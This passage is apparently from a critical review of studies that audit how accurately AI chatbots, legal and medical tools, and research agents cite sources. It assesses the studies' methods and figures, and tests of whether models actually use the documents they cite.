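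They used five criteria. *Factuality* covers accuracy and invented information, and *timeliness* covers outdated information. *Consistency* is whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings of a question. *Civic responsibility* includes balance and not spreading misinformation. *Transparency* covers citations, admitting uncertainty and separating fact from opinion, so a poor mark for it does not necessarily mean that a citation was wrong.

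The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and one failed to give a coherent answer. The chatbots also varied in how clearly they attributed claims to sources.

Several chatbots also described rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout it. Checking each claim against its source can miss this, as it can miss other omissions, because a government page about the rules in England could support every sentence in the answer.

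The coverage was less measured. The headline of Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* omits the many accurate answers. The article gives the number of models as five. According to a notice on the page, an AI assistant drafted it from Full Fact's announcement, and an editor checked and approved it.

Full Fact has a reason to find faults, because it argues that AI companies need independent auditors and offers its benchmark as a way to fill the gap. It also wrote the model answers. It published a mixed verdict, which counts in its favour, and the benchmark is a clear advance on its earlier practice of collecting mistakes, such as its report that Grok mistook footage of a fire in Glasgow for an incident in Tel Aviv.

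Another audit from 2026 was more favourable to chatbots. The American broadcaster NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked chatbots about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. NPR published these favourable results even though it has much the same interests as the other broadcasters. The test concerned false stories rather than citations, so it doesn't show that the sourcing problems of 2025 have gone away.

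### Wrong law, and right law with the wrong citation

Lawyers can buy specialised research tools that answer from databases of cases and statutes. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free* quotes promises that three companies behind these tools made in 2023 about hallucinations (false or invented output). Casetext spoke of "eliminating" them, Thomson Reuters of avoiding them, and LexisNexis of "hallucination-free" legal citations. All three credited methods such as RAG.

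Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), mainly from Stanford University, tested these promises in *Hallucination-Free*. They wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and registered them in advance, which made it harder to drop inconvenient ones later. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary by the research team, reports hallucination rates of more than 17 per cent for LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, and more than 34 per cent for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters. All three made fewer errors than general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

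The team counted two kinds of hallucination, and infoDOCKET (2024), a library news site, reproduces the definitions. An answer is *incorrect* if it describes the law wrongly or makes a factual error. It is *misgrounded* if it describes the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. These are failures of correctness and support, respectively. For example, the claim that Anne Corrie borrowed four pounds from Mrs Dunn would be incorrect. The claim that the harbour wall fell on 1 March 1887 would be misgrounded if it cited the newspaper report, which mentions only the surveyor's visit.

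The summary describes the 17 per cent as the share of queries for which the tools "produced incorrect information". That is too simple, because under the team's own definitions an answer can be a hallucination and still get the law right. The difference may matter little to a lawyer, because a court expects an authority for each point of law, and citing a case that does not support the point is a problem even if the point is correct.

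LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free legal citations." If that means only that every cited case exists, the company could keep its promise with a tool that cites irrelevant cases. Many customers may have thought it also meant that the cases would support the tool's answers.

The researchers wrote questions to probe the tools' performance rather than sampling what lawyers ordinarily ask. Some questions contained mistaken premises, which the tools occasionally spotted. Writing questions this way is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the rates may not match those in routine work, where more questions could be easy. With about 200 questions, the rates have margins of error of five to seven points, too small to explain the gap between Westlaw's tool and the others. The rates are shares of all questions, whereas Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate leaves out correct answers.

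Thomson Reuters had issued a statement about the paper by 24 May 2024, a day after infoDOCKET first reported on the paper. The summary then gave only 17 per cent, or one query in six. The later version added Westlaw's result, and its title now gives the rate as one in six "or More".

The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the tools it covers date from 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI* (2026), a commentary on a site for law librarians, advises readers to treat the study with caution because the products appear to be older versions. This is fair, since a lawyer in late 2026 cannot use the rates to judge how often the current tools fail. The distinction between incorrect and misgrounded answers is still useful.

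### Chatbots and medical librarians on the same questions

Medical librarians often search the research literature for doctors and summarize what they find. In *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (2026), Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center compared such summaries with chatbots' answers to the same 45 questions about treatments, the likely course of a disease, and causes. Between January and April 2025, they collected answers from the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.0 Flash), Copilot, DeepSeek (R1) and Grok-3.

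The chatbots then reduced every summary, including the librarians', to a list of key points. Librarians checked the lists, and pairs of librarians judged how closely each chatbot's points matched those from their colleague's summary.

| How the key points compared | Answers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same points | 47 | 21 |
| Agreement on shared points, with extra points from the librarian | 81 | 36 |
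| Agreement on shared points, with extra points from the chatbot | 19 | 8 |
| Agreement on shared points, with extra points from both | 51 | 23 |
| Disagreement on one point | 26 | 12 |
| No agreement | 1 | 0.4 |

The chatbot and the librarian contradicted each other in only 27 of the 225 answers, or 12 per cent. Most of the other differences were points that one included and the other left out, so the abstract's leading figure, "Total Alignment" in 20.9 per cent of answers, is not an accuracy rate. These omissions are unsurprising, because the librarians' summaries averaged 1,668 words, while the chatbots' averages ranged from 286 words for Copilot to 497 for Grok-3.

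A chatbot could disagree with the librarian without being wrong. The only answer with no agreement at all came from ChatGPT, on whether early signs of damage predict how well stroke patients recover. It cited a paper that supported the opposite view to the librarian's, and other chatbots mentioned that view as one of several. Blasingame and colleagues had no doctors to settle such questions, so they deliberately did not treat their own summaries as the right answers.

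The set-up favoured the chatbots in some ways. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot wrote the questions in a standard format that names the patient, the treatment or exposure, the comparison and the outcome. Doctors' real questions are often less complete. A librarian with medical training removed questions that made no sense, such as one about people with type 2 diabetes whose blood sugar was normal at diagnosis. The three chatbots did not do significantly better on their own questions than on each other's, so any advantage came from the format rather than from having written the questions.

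The grading could have favoured the librarians, since one member of each pair had written the summary being compared with the chatbot's answer, and both knew which text came from the chatbot. The librarians also had a professional interest in the result, as summarising evidence is part of their job. Their conclusions are still fairly generous to the chatbots. They point out that 70 of the chatbots' answers contained points missing from the librarian's much longer summary, and suggest using chatbots as a second opinion, though nobody has yet checked whether those extra points are true.

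The differences between chatbots were too small to rank them. Gemini matched the librarian completely on 13 of its 45 answers and Grok-3 on 7, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Blasingame and colleagues have not yet checked the references in detail. In an earlier study of their hospital's private version of GPT-4, they could not confirm that many of its references existed, and none came with links. This time, ChatGPT included links in all its answers, Gemini in 91 per cent, Copilot in 84 per cent and Grok-3 in 60 per cent, while DeepSeek gave no direct links. Links make it much quicker to confirm that a paper exists, but not to confirm that it supports the answer.

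## Large automated audits of answers drawn from the web

The European broadcasters needed 271 journalists to grade 2,709 answers. An audit graded by software can cover hundreds of thousands of citations, enough to compare many models across many subjects. But the software makes mistakes, and it can only grade pages it can download.

### Three scores for each citation

The biggest of these audits is CiteTrace, which *Verified Misguidance* introduced in 2026. It uses 11,200 questions, 400 from each of 28 Stack Exchange communities, which are question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law, bicycles and programming. The researchers chose communities where good answers require expertise and affect real decisions, and where companies have a reason to influence the answers.

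Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the researchers put every question to ten models with web search, two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. The answers contained about 1.27 million citations, of which they could check 761,495. GPT-4o-mini, a small and by then old model, sorted the questions, pages and statements into categories, which the researchers converted into three scores from 1 to 5. They counted a score of 1 or 2 as a failure.

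| Score | What it measures | Example of a failure | Citations that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether the page supports the statement | Advice on swimming in dirty water, citing a page about chlorine | 30.6 |
| Suitability | Whether this type of publisher is credible on the page's subject | A fitness app's blog on exercising after giving blood | 27.1 |
| Alignment | Whether the page's purpose fits the question | A sales page cited for a simple fact | 5.1 |

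Most of the 30.6 per cent are unsupported claims, although the abstract describes them as citations that "distort their sources". In 24.5 per cent of all citations, the statement's main claim was nowhere on the page. In another 6.1 per cent, it came from a loosely related part of the page or from a different context. The clearest distortions score 3 or 4, which counts as a pass, and make up another 8.2 per cent of citations. "The Board will pay for repairs in April" would score 4, because Anne Corrie's letter contains a weaker version of the claim. "Corrie borrowed four pounds from Mrs Dunn" would score 3, because the letter contradicts it. Only 61.2 per cent of citations got full marks, the figure closest to citation precision.

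To rate suitability, the researchers drew up a table that scores six types of publisher on each of ten subjects, and 100 specialists checked the scores. On medicine, a government page scores 5 and a personal blog scores 1. A forum scores 5 on programming, where other programmers have often tested the advice.

The score depends on the type of page, so a cancer specialist's blog gets the same mark as a crank's. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, lists other things that make a source adequate, including a study's design, its date and the people it covered. The score also uses the page's subject instead of the question's. The holiday-cottage website that mentions the Penmouth harbour wall would probably count as a company page about travel, which scores 3 and passes, even if it is poor evidence for 1887.

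Blogs and social media supplied 29 per cent of the citations, companies 21 per cent, official bodies 18 per cent and research papers 9 per cent. Suitability failures were more common in medicine, law and finance (38 per cent) than elsewhere (21 per cent). Some of this difference comes from the scoring table, which is stricter about those three subjects.

### Faithful citations to poor sources

The models differed much more on fidelity and suitability than on alignment. The table's last column gives the share of each model's answers with at least one failure of any kind, counting only answers with a citation that the researchers could check.

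| Model | Fidelity failures (%) | Suitability failures (%) | Checked citations per answer | Answers with any failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3 | 30.1 | 5.3 | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1 | 31.7 | 12.7 | 89.5 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0 | 31.5 | 6.8 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0 | 33.5 | 7.2 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 30.1 | 12.7 | 94.0 |
| Sonar | 34.1 | 30.0 | 11.4 | 94.0 |
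| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5 | 24.8 | 8.8 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 84.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6 | 24.6 | 9.0 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9 | 14.3 | 6.4 | 89.7 |

GPT-5 took 42 per cent of its citations from official bodies and 5 per cent from blogs, but the pages it cited often did not support its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers usually matched the pages it cited, but 32 per cent of those pages were blogs. No model did well on both the quality of its sources and how closely its answers matched them, which *Verified Misguidance* calls a trade-off.

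The results don't show that a model must give up one quality to gain the other, as that word suggests. Anthropic's and Google's models cited unsuitable sources at the same rate, 31 per cent, yet Google's had more than twice as many fidelity failures. OpenAI's and xAI's models had similar rates of fidelity failure, but xAI's cited unsuitable sources twice as often. The pattern comes largely from the contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI, and with only five providers it may be a coincidence.

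### The provider's search system

Models from the same provider had similar scores. According to *Verified Misguidance*, the provider accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in suitability and 88 per cent of the variation in fidelity. The paper suggests this is because the provider's search system selects the pages a model receives, and the model affects only how it uses them.

Perplexity's two models fit this explanation well. Sonar Reasoning Pro, which works through a problem before answering, had about half Sonar's rate of fidelity failures, while their suitability scores were almost the same. OpenAI's models fit it less well, because GPT-5 mini failed on suitability nearly twice as often as GPT-5 with the same search tool. The model therefore seems to affect which pages an answer cites.

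The percentages also apply only to the differences between the ten models' average scores, which are small compared with the variation from one citation to the next. The model that wrote an answer explains about 4 per cent of the variation in suitability between individual citations, and the provider accounts for 96 per cent of that 4 per cent. Differences between providers also reflect more than search, since each company trains its own models and returns citations in its own format. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of search and writing, because the companies do not let outsiders hold one fixed and vary the other.

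### Missing pages and doubtful grades

The researchers could fetch only 58.3 per cent of the cited web addresses, which covered 63.2 per cent of the citations. Many websites block automated visitors. About 68 per cent of addresses on forums and question-and-answer sites failed, compared with 20 per cent on news sites.

It is doubtful whether the failure rates in *Verified Misguidance* are lower bounds. The paper treats them as such on the grounds that the missing pages tend to be of less suitable types, but forum pages fail on suitability only if they are about medicine, law or finance. A missing forum page about programming would have received full marks. The software also could not read PDFs, which made up 17 per cent of GPT-5's citations and often came from official or research sources.

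The fidelity grades raise more serious doubts. In tests on 200 citations, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three people about 90 per cent of the time. If it were equally accurate on good and bad citations, correcting for its errors would lower the 30.6 per cent to about 26. But one published example of a "fabricated" claim appears to be largely sound. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 per cent of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, citing a page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public-health agency. The citation got the lowest mark because the figure is not on the page. However, the page estimates 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, which means that 99.4 per cent survived. The page does not support GPT-5's added opinion that death alone was too narrow a standard, but it does support the number.

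The way the researchers extracted statements may also have affected the ranking, in which OpenAI and xAI had the highest rates of fidelity failure. For those two companies and Perplexity, the researchers took the two sentences before each citation marker. A good citation could look bad if one of those sentences relied on a different page.

For Anthropic, the researchers used the "cited_text" field that comes with each citation. In the example about giving blood, the text attributed to Claude Haiku 4.5 is identical to the fitness blog's sentence, except that it omits the opening word, "Basically". The model may have copied the sentence. But if the field contains the page's words instead of the model's, the judge was comparing the page with itself, and Anthropic's low failure rates would be weak evidence that its models' answers match their sources. Readers would need to know whose words the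 field contains before relying on the ranking.

### Whether the failures are independent

*Verified Misguidance* argues that the three kinds of failure are independent, so that failing one test makes a citation neither more nor less likely to fail another. As evidence, it points out that 0.42 per cent of citations failed all three tests, which is what multiplying the three failure rates predicts (0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051). This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because links between pairs of tests can cancel each other out. Independence also predicts how many citations should fail in other combinations:

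| Citations that failed on | Predicted if independent (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity alone | 21.2 | 22.2 |
| Suitability alone | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Alignment alone | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fidelity and suitability, with or without alignment | 8.3 | 6.6 |

(The last observed figure is derived from the published ones.) Fidelity and suitability failures occurred together less often than they would if they were independent, and with this many citations, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Pooling OpenAI's models with Anthropic's would produce this result, since each group mostly had a different kind of failure. The claim of a trade-off is therefore inconsistent with the claim of exact independence.

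The test results are close enough to independent that knowing whether a source supports a claim is still little help in judging whether the source is suitable. About 53 per cent of citations failed at least one of the three tests, and checking only fidelity would have missed over two-fifths of those citations.

### From one bad citation to one bad answer

Most answers have several citations, so even with a low failure rate, an answer has a good chance of containing a bad one. If 12.3 per cent of a model's citations fail, as with Claude Haiku 4.5 on fidelity, and each fails independently, an answer with ten citations has a 73 per cent chance of including at least one bad one (1 − 0.877¹⁰). The failure rate would have to be about 1 per cent for nine out of ten such answers to have no bad citations.

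Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 5.3 checked citations per answer. If failures were independent, about half of its answers would contain a fidelity failure, but only 35.6 per cent did. Some of the gap arises because the number of citations varies between answers, though failures probably also cluster in particular answers. If so, a reader who finds one bad citation has more reason to check the others in the same answer.

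*Verified Misguidance* gives two figures for how many users meet at least one misleading citation: "up to 96%" in the abstract and "up to 90%" in the introduction. The detailed results support the higher figure, which is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning, the worst of the ten models. But it is a share of that model's answers, not of its users, and it includes accurate citations to unsuitable pages, which may not have misled anyone. The share of answers with a fidelity failure ranged from 35.6 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.8 per cent for the same Grok model.

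### Same-day news in six languages

CiteTrace measures support and suitability but not whether the answers are correct. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested correctness on news that was only hours old. The Stanford-led team took articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each service, 2,100 in all. Each question had five options and asked for a detail such as a number, a place or who said something.

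| Chatbot | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 |

These are impressive results for events that none of the models could have learned about in training. When the team turned off web search for the questions from the English service, accuracy fell to between 51 and 61 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

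Giving the chatbots five answers to choose from raised their scores, however. When the team asked the same questions with and without these options on one day in April, average accuracy was 87 per cent with them and about 70 per cent without. Removing the options lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. People rarely give a chatbot answers to choose from, so the lower figures are closer to ordinary use. Gemini 3 Flash ranked first on questions it had generated itself, but its lead over Grok 4 is too small to matter.

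Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Accuracy averaged 79 per cent in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other five services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), the team's own summary, reports that even without GPT-4o mini, the error rate was about 16 per cent in Hindi and 5 to 8 per cent elsewhere.

The chatbots could read and write Hindi well, but they often failed to find Hindi articles. For Hindi questions, they cited the English Wikipedia more often than any other website. In one case, a BBC Hindi article reported that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that put the figure at 10 to 12 per cent, and answered 10. The gap may be smaller for people in India, because the team sent all its questions from American servers, which may have brought up more English pages. The Hindi service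 also published more local stories, which the chatbots handled badly in every language.

Three models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8 per cent, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7 per cent, it had found a page on the same subject with different details (source substitution). Misreading the right page accounted for only 3.3 per cent. All three models agreed on the cause in just over half of the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but failing to find the right page was clearly a bigger problem than misreading it.

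Some of the substituted answers may be correct. Suzgun and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the BBC's, but the industry site's figure for sailors could be right for another year or another definition. They also marked answers literally. On the length of the border between India and Bangladesh, the BBC's rounded "2,500 miles" and the usual figure of 4,096 kilometres matched different options, and only the BBC's counted.

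The audit recorded which websites the chatbots cited but not whether those pages supported the answers. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The BBC tries to keep AI companies' software off its site, so this difference may have more to do with which companies comply than with how well their search works. Claude 4.5 Sonnet still answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly, presumably because other outlets had reported the same facts.

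### Questions that contain a mistake

Because people often misremember the news they ask about, the team altered one fact in each of 100 questions from the English service and put the altered questions to four of the chatbots. In one, it asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the American government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave the figure as 53 per cent but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform.

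On ordinary questions, these four chatbots were right 88 to 96 per cent of the time. They did much worse on the altered ones:

| Chatbot | Noticed the false premise (%) | Chose the right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet often flagged the mistake but still chose a wrong option. A user in a conversation could have read the warning, so the last column probably understates how useful these two were. GPT-5 usually gave no warning.

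Grok 4's result is harder to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that its search often found the correct facts even when it had not detected the mistake. But in the published examples, the right choice seems to be "Insufficient information to answer", which a chatbot might also choose because it had found nothing. Grok 4 may therefore have given some right answers for the wrong reason.

Each score is based on 100 questions and has a margin of error of up to ten points. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5's score is too low for chance to explain. The test covered four days of English-language news, and a model made the alterations, so real users' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. Apertus showed the same weakness with a fixed set of documents, so the weakness is not confined to news or web search.

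### Medical statements and their sources

The best-known automated audit in medicine is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. A model writes medical questions like those people ask online, the chatbots answer with sources, and a model judge checks each statement. Stanford HAI's *Generating medical errors: GenAI and erroneous medical references*, which covers an earlier version, reports that the judge agreed with a consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

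The published study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 statement-source pairs. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not fully support. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30 per cent of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

These two figures imply that many of GPT-4o's answers had no unsupported statements and others had many. If each statement had an independent 30 per cent chance of being unsupported, an answer with only two statements would have a 51 per cent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. The answers were probably much longer, since the study has about ten pairs per answer on average. GPT-4o's 30 per cent is close to the average for CiteTrace, but the two studies used different questions, models and rules for what counts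 as a failure, so the similarity does not show that nothing changed between them.

### Long reports by research agents

*Research agents*, often sold as "deep research", run many searches and write a long report with citations. They usually split the work among several components, each a model with its own instructions. *Searchers* summarise web pages, *researchers* turn the summaries into notes, and an *orchestrator* assembles the report. A fact or its citation can get lost whenever one component passes material to the next.

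To find out where this happens, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each component's sentences with the material it had received, in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* Suppose the notes record that the Penmouth wall fell on 1 March, citing Corrie's letter, and that the surveyor came on 7 March, citing the newspaper. If the orchestrator writes that the surveyor came six days after the collapse and cites only the newspaper, its citations are *insufficient*. If it cites nothing, the sentence is *uncited*. Using a note that had no source is also a mistake, even if the note is true. If the orchestrator adds that two fishermen drowned, which isn't in the notes, that is a *hallucination*.

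They tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. The table gives the share of sampled sentences with a mistake of any kind.

| System | Searcher, working on one page (%) | Researcher (%) | Orchestrator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 3.8 | 70.8 | 30.9 |
| MS-Agent | 0.9 | 46.6 | 16.8 |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9 | 50.0 | 92.5 |

Components that handled a single page rarely made errors. AI-Q's searcher only copied extracts at this stage, but when it summarised several pages together, its error rate was 62 per cent. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on a small model, which may explain its orchestrator's very poor result.

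Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in AI-Q's finished reports to their origin, since a bad note does no harm unless it reaches the report. The orchestrator had introduced 84.7 per cent of them. About 31 per cent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults. Many of the unsupported claims in these reports may therefore have had a source that the system failed to cite correctly.

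Some of these errors are easy to fix. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material, and giving it extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes, raised citation recall by about five percentage points without making the reports worse. The error rates are approximate, because the judge, GPT-5 mini, chose the same label as people for 76 per cent of 50 sampled sentences.

Results for commercial agents vary with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites figures from two benchmarks. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks from 2025, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 per cent for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored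 65 per cent for citation quality. That score measures how well reports met detailed lists of requirements, not the share of citations that supported their claims.

Even at the best of these rates, with 94 per cent of citations good, a report with 50 citations will contain three bad ones on average. If the failures are independent, only about one such report in 22 will contain none.

The errors can look minor. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, found that the citations did not support 10 to 20 per cent of the claims. One report stated that the British competition regulator had closed its investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the official page it cited gives the date as 3 November. Another report gave the correct price for a company takeover but cited a page that did not exist. The researchers searched for the page in the Wayback Machine,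 an archive of old web pages, and concluded that it had never existed. That is likely, though the archive doesn't hold every page.

Long reports are also hard for software to check, because the evidence for one claim may be spread across a whole document. In *DeepFact* (2026), a checker that runs its own searches for each claim was right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.5 per cent for the best conventional fact-checking software. But if 94 per cent of an agent's citations were good, and even the better checker were equally accurate on good and bad ones, about three-quarters of the citations it flagged would be false alarms.

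*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no test of research agents that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source. CiteTrace comes close for shorter answers, but it rates the type of source rather than the individual source.

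## Experiments on whether a model used the source it cites

Audits of web answers can show whether a page supports a claim, but not whether the model used the page. An answer from memory with a well-chosen citation looks just like one based on the document, so experimenters change the documents or the model's internal state and see whether the output changes.

Wallat and colleagues drew this distinction for RAG citations in December 2024. They argue that if a cited document had a causal effect on a claim, altering the relevant information in the document should change the answer or how the model reaches it, and adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation. They tested only the second prediction, because they thought testing the first required a better understanding of models' inner workings.

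Other researchers also require a cited source to have affected the text, but they don't run such tests. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its criteria for company sustainability reports, which model judges and human experts grade. A grader who has only the report and its sources can't check whether the requirement is met.

### One date and three documents

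Suppose the fall of the Penmouth harbour wall is famous enough that a chatbot could have learned its date, 1 March 1887, in training. An experimenter gives the chatbot Anne Corrie's letter, the newspaper report that mentions only the surveyor's visit, and a leaflet about boat trips. The chatbot writes "The wall fell on 1 March 1887" and cites the letter. The experimenter then makes one change to the documents and asks again, restoring the originals before each new change.

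| Change | Result that suggests the chatbot used the letter | Result that suggests it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alter "Tuesday" to "Wednesday" in the letter | It answers 2 March. | It still answers 1 March and cites the letter. |
| Remove the letter | It replies that the documents give no date. | It still answers 1 March and cites the newspaper. |
| Add the words "on 1 March 1887" to the leaflet | It still cites only the letter. | It cites the leaflet. |

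None of these results is conclusive. If the chatbot can give the date without the letter, it may still have relied on the letter when it had it. If it cites the leaflet, it probably chooses citations by matching words, but it could still have taken the date from the letter. Altering the letter is the most informative change because the letter then conflicts with the chatbot's memory, but that conflict did not exist when the chatbot first answered.

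### Altering what the documents say

In *Cited but Unused* (2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge ran the alteration test on six open models, Llama-3.1-8B and five sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model answered 800 questions from retrieved passages. Software looked for a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. It then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again.

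Qwen2.5-7B answered 29 June 1967 when given passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967. The answer is obviously wrong, but it shows that the model used the passages. The same model answered that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 when its passages gave 1866. The model's date is right, but it cited two passages that no longer contained that date.

The smallest Qwen model kept the original number in 1.2 per cent of the cases that gave a clear result, compared with 13.3 per cent for the largest Qwen model and 15.7 per cent for Llama. The four larger models included citations in 89 to 100 per cent of the answers that kept the original number, about as often as when they followed the passages.

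The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Distance from the true date | Qwen2.5-7B kept the original (%) | Qwen2.5-14B kept the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2 | 13.3 |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3 | 17.6 |

Rejecting a wildly wrong date is reasonable, so the top row is the best guide to how often these two models relied on memory. Qwen2.5-7B followed the altered passages in 191 of the 220 cases where it could give the original number without any passages. The ability to answer from memory is therefore weak evidence that a model did so.

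Qwen2.5-14B's answers were often more useful because they pointed out possible errors in the passages. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, its answer gave that date with a warning that the passages might contain an error. In about a quarter of its cases, the answer included both the altered and original numbers and an objection to the source. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as using the passages.

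Small oversights can distort this test. At first, Abbas and colleagues altered the passages but not their titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

They also found that four entailment models, the usual software for checking support, could not distinguish answers based on the passages from answers given from memory. The altered passages contradicted the answers from memory, but the entailment models failed to detect the wrong numbers. The paper's explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, does not fit this test but does fit ordinary use, where memory and source often agree and even a perfect check of support would find nothing wrong.

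### Removing documents one at a time

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, describe a system that removes each retrieved document in turn and has the model answer again. It scores the document's influence as

0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Each change is scored from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). The system labels a cited document "used" if it scores above a cut-off and a "hallucinated citation" if it scores below, even though the document is real. It labels uncited documents either "uncited influential" or "low influence".

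Faizan and Alharthi tested Qwen2.5-3B on 7,405 questions. It answered 53.5 per cent correctly, and its citations scored 71.6 out of 100 for matching the documents the question set's creators listed as evidence. Neither figure measures whether the model used the sources it cited. The removal test needs about 11 answers per question, so they switched it off for the full run and report its results for a single question.

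That question was whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two expected documents. The removal test labelled one of these "used" and the other a "hallucinated citation". It also found that seven of the eight uncited documents were influential.

The mismatch between the documents the model cited and those that affected it may be less striking than it looks, because the average influence score was 0.97. If that is the average for the ten documents, none can have scored below about 0.65, so removing even a "low influence" document changed most of the answer or its citations. The cut-off for that label is normally the median score, so the labels mainly rank the documents against one another.

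The score also counts changes in wording that don't affect the meaning. "The wall fell on 1 March 1887" and "It collapsed on Tuesday 1 March 1887" share 4 of their 10 distinct words, so the change in words is 0.6, although the date is the same. The Derrickson result may mean only that the model phrased its answer differently each time.

### Facts that appear in more than one place

Removing a document can also make it look useless when the model did rely on it. If the newspaper had also given the date of the collapse, the chatbot could have answered from either the newspaper or the letter alone. Removing them one at a time would then suggest that it relied on neither.

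Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this problem in long illustrated documents, where the text often repeats a number from a chart. In a sample from one standard test, about a fifth of the questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the listed evidence. They took the questions of this kind that a model had answered correctly and masked parts of the document.

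OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 30 of 32 questions correctly with the listed evidence masked, but only 17 with every known copy of it masked. The other 13 answers, 41 per cent of the 32, therefore depended on the document, which masking only the listed evidence would not have shown. For three small models, the share was 46 to 56 per cent. The 17 remaining correct answers could have come from the model's memory, an undiscovered copy or other clues. Yuan and colleagues point out that even masking every copy doesn't show which one the model read.

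The Shapley value is one way to share credit between overlapping documents. It averages what each document adds to every possible combination of the others. If the letter and the newspaper each suffice for the date, each gets half the credit instead of none. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies this to dividing revenue among the documents behind a summary. Ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations, so the paper develops an approximation. An equal split may be fair for sharing money, but it also doesn't show which document the model read.

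### Planting words in the wrong document

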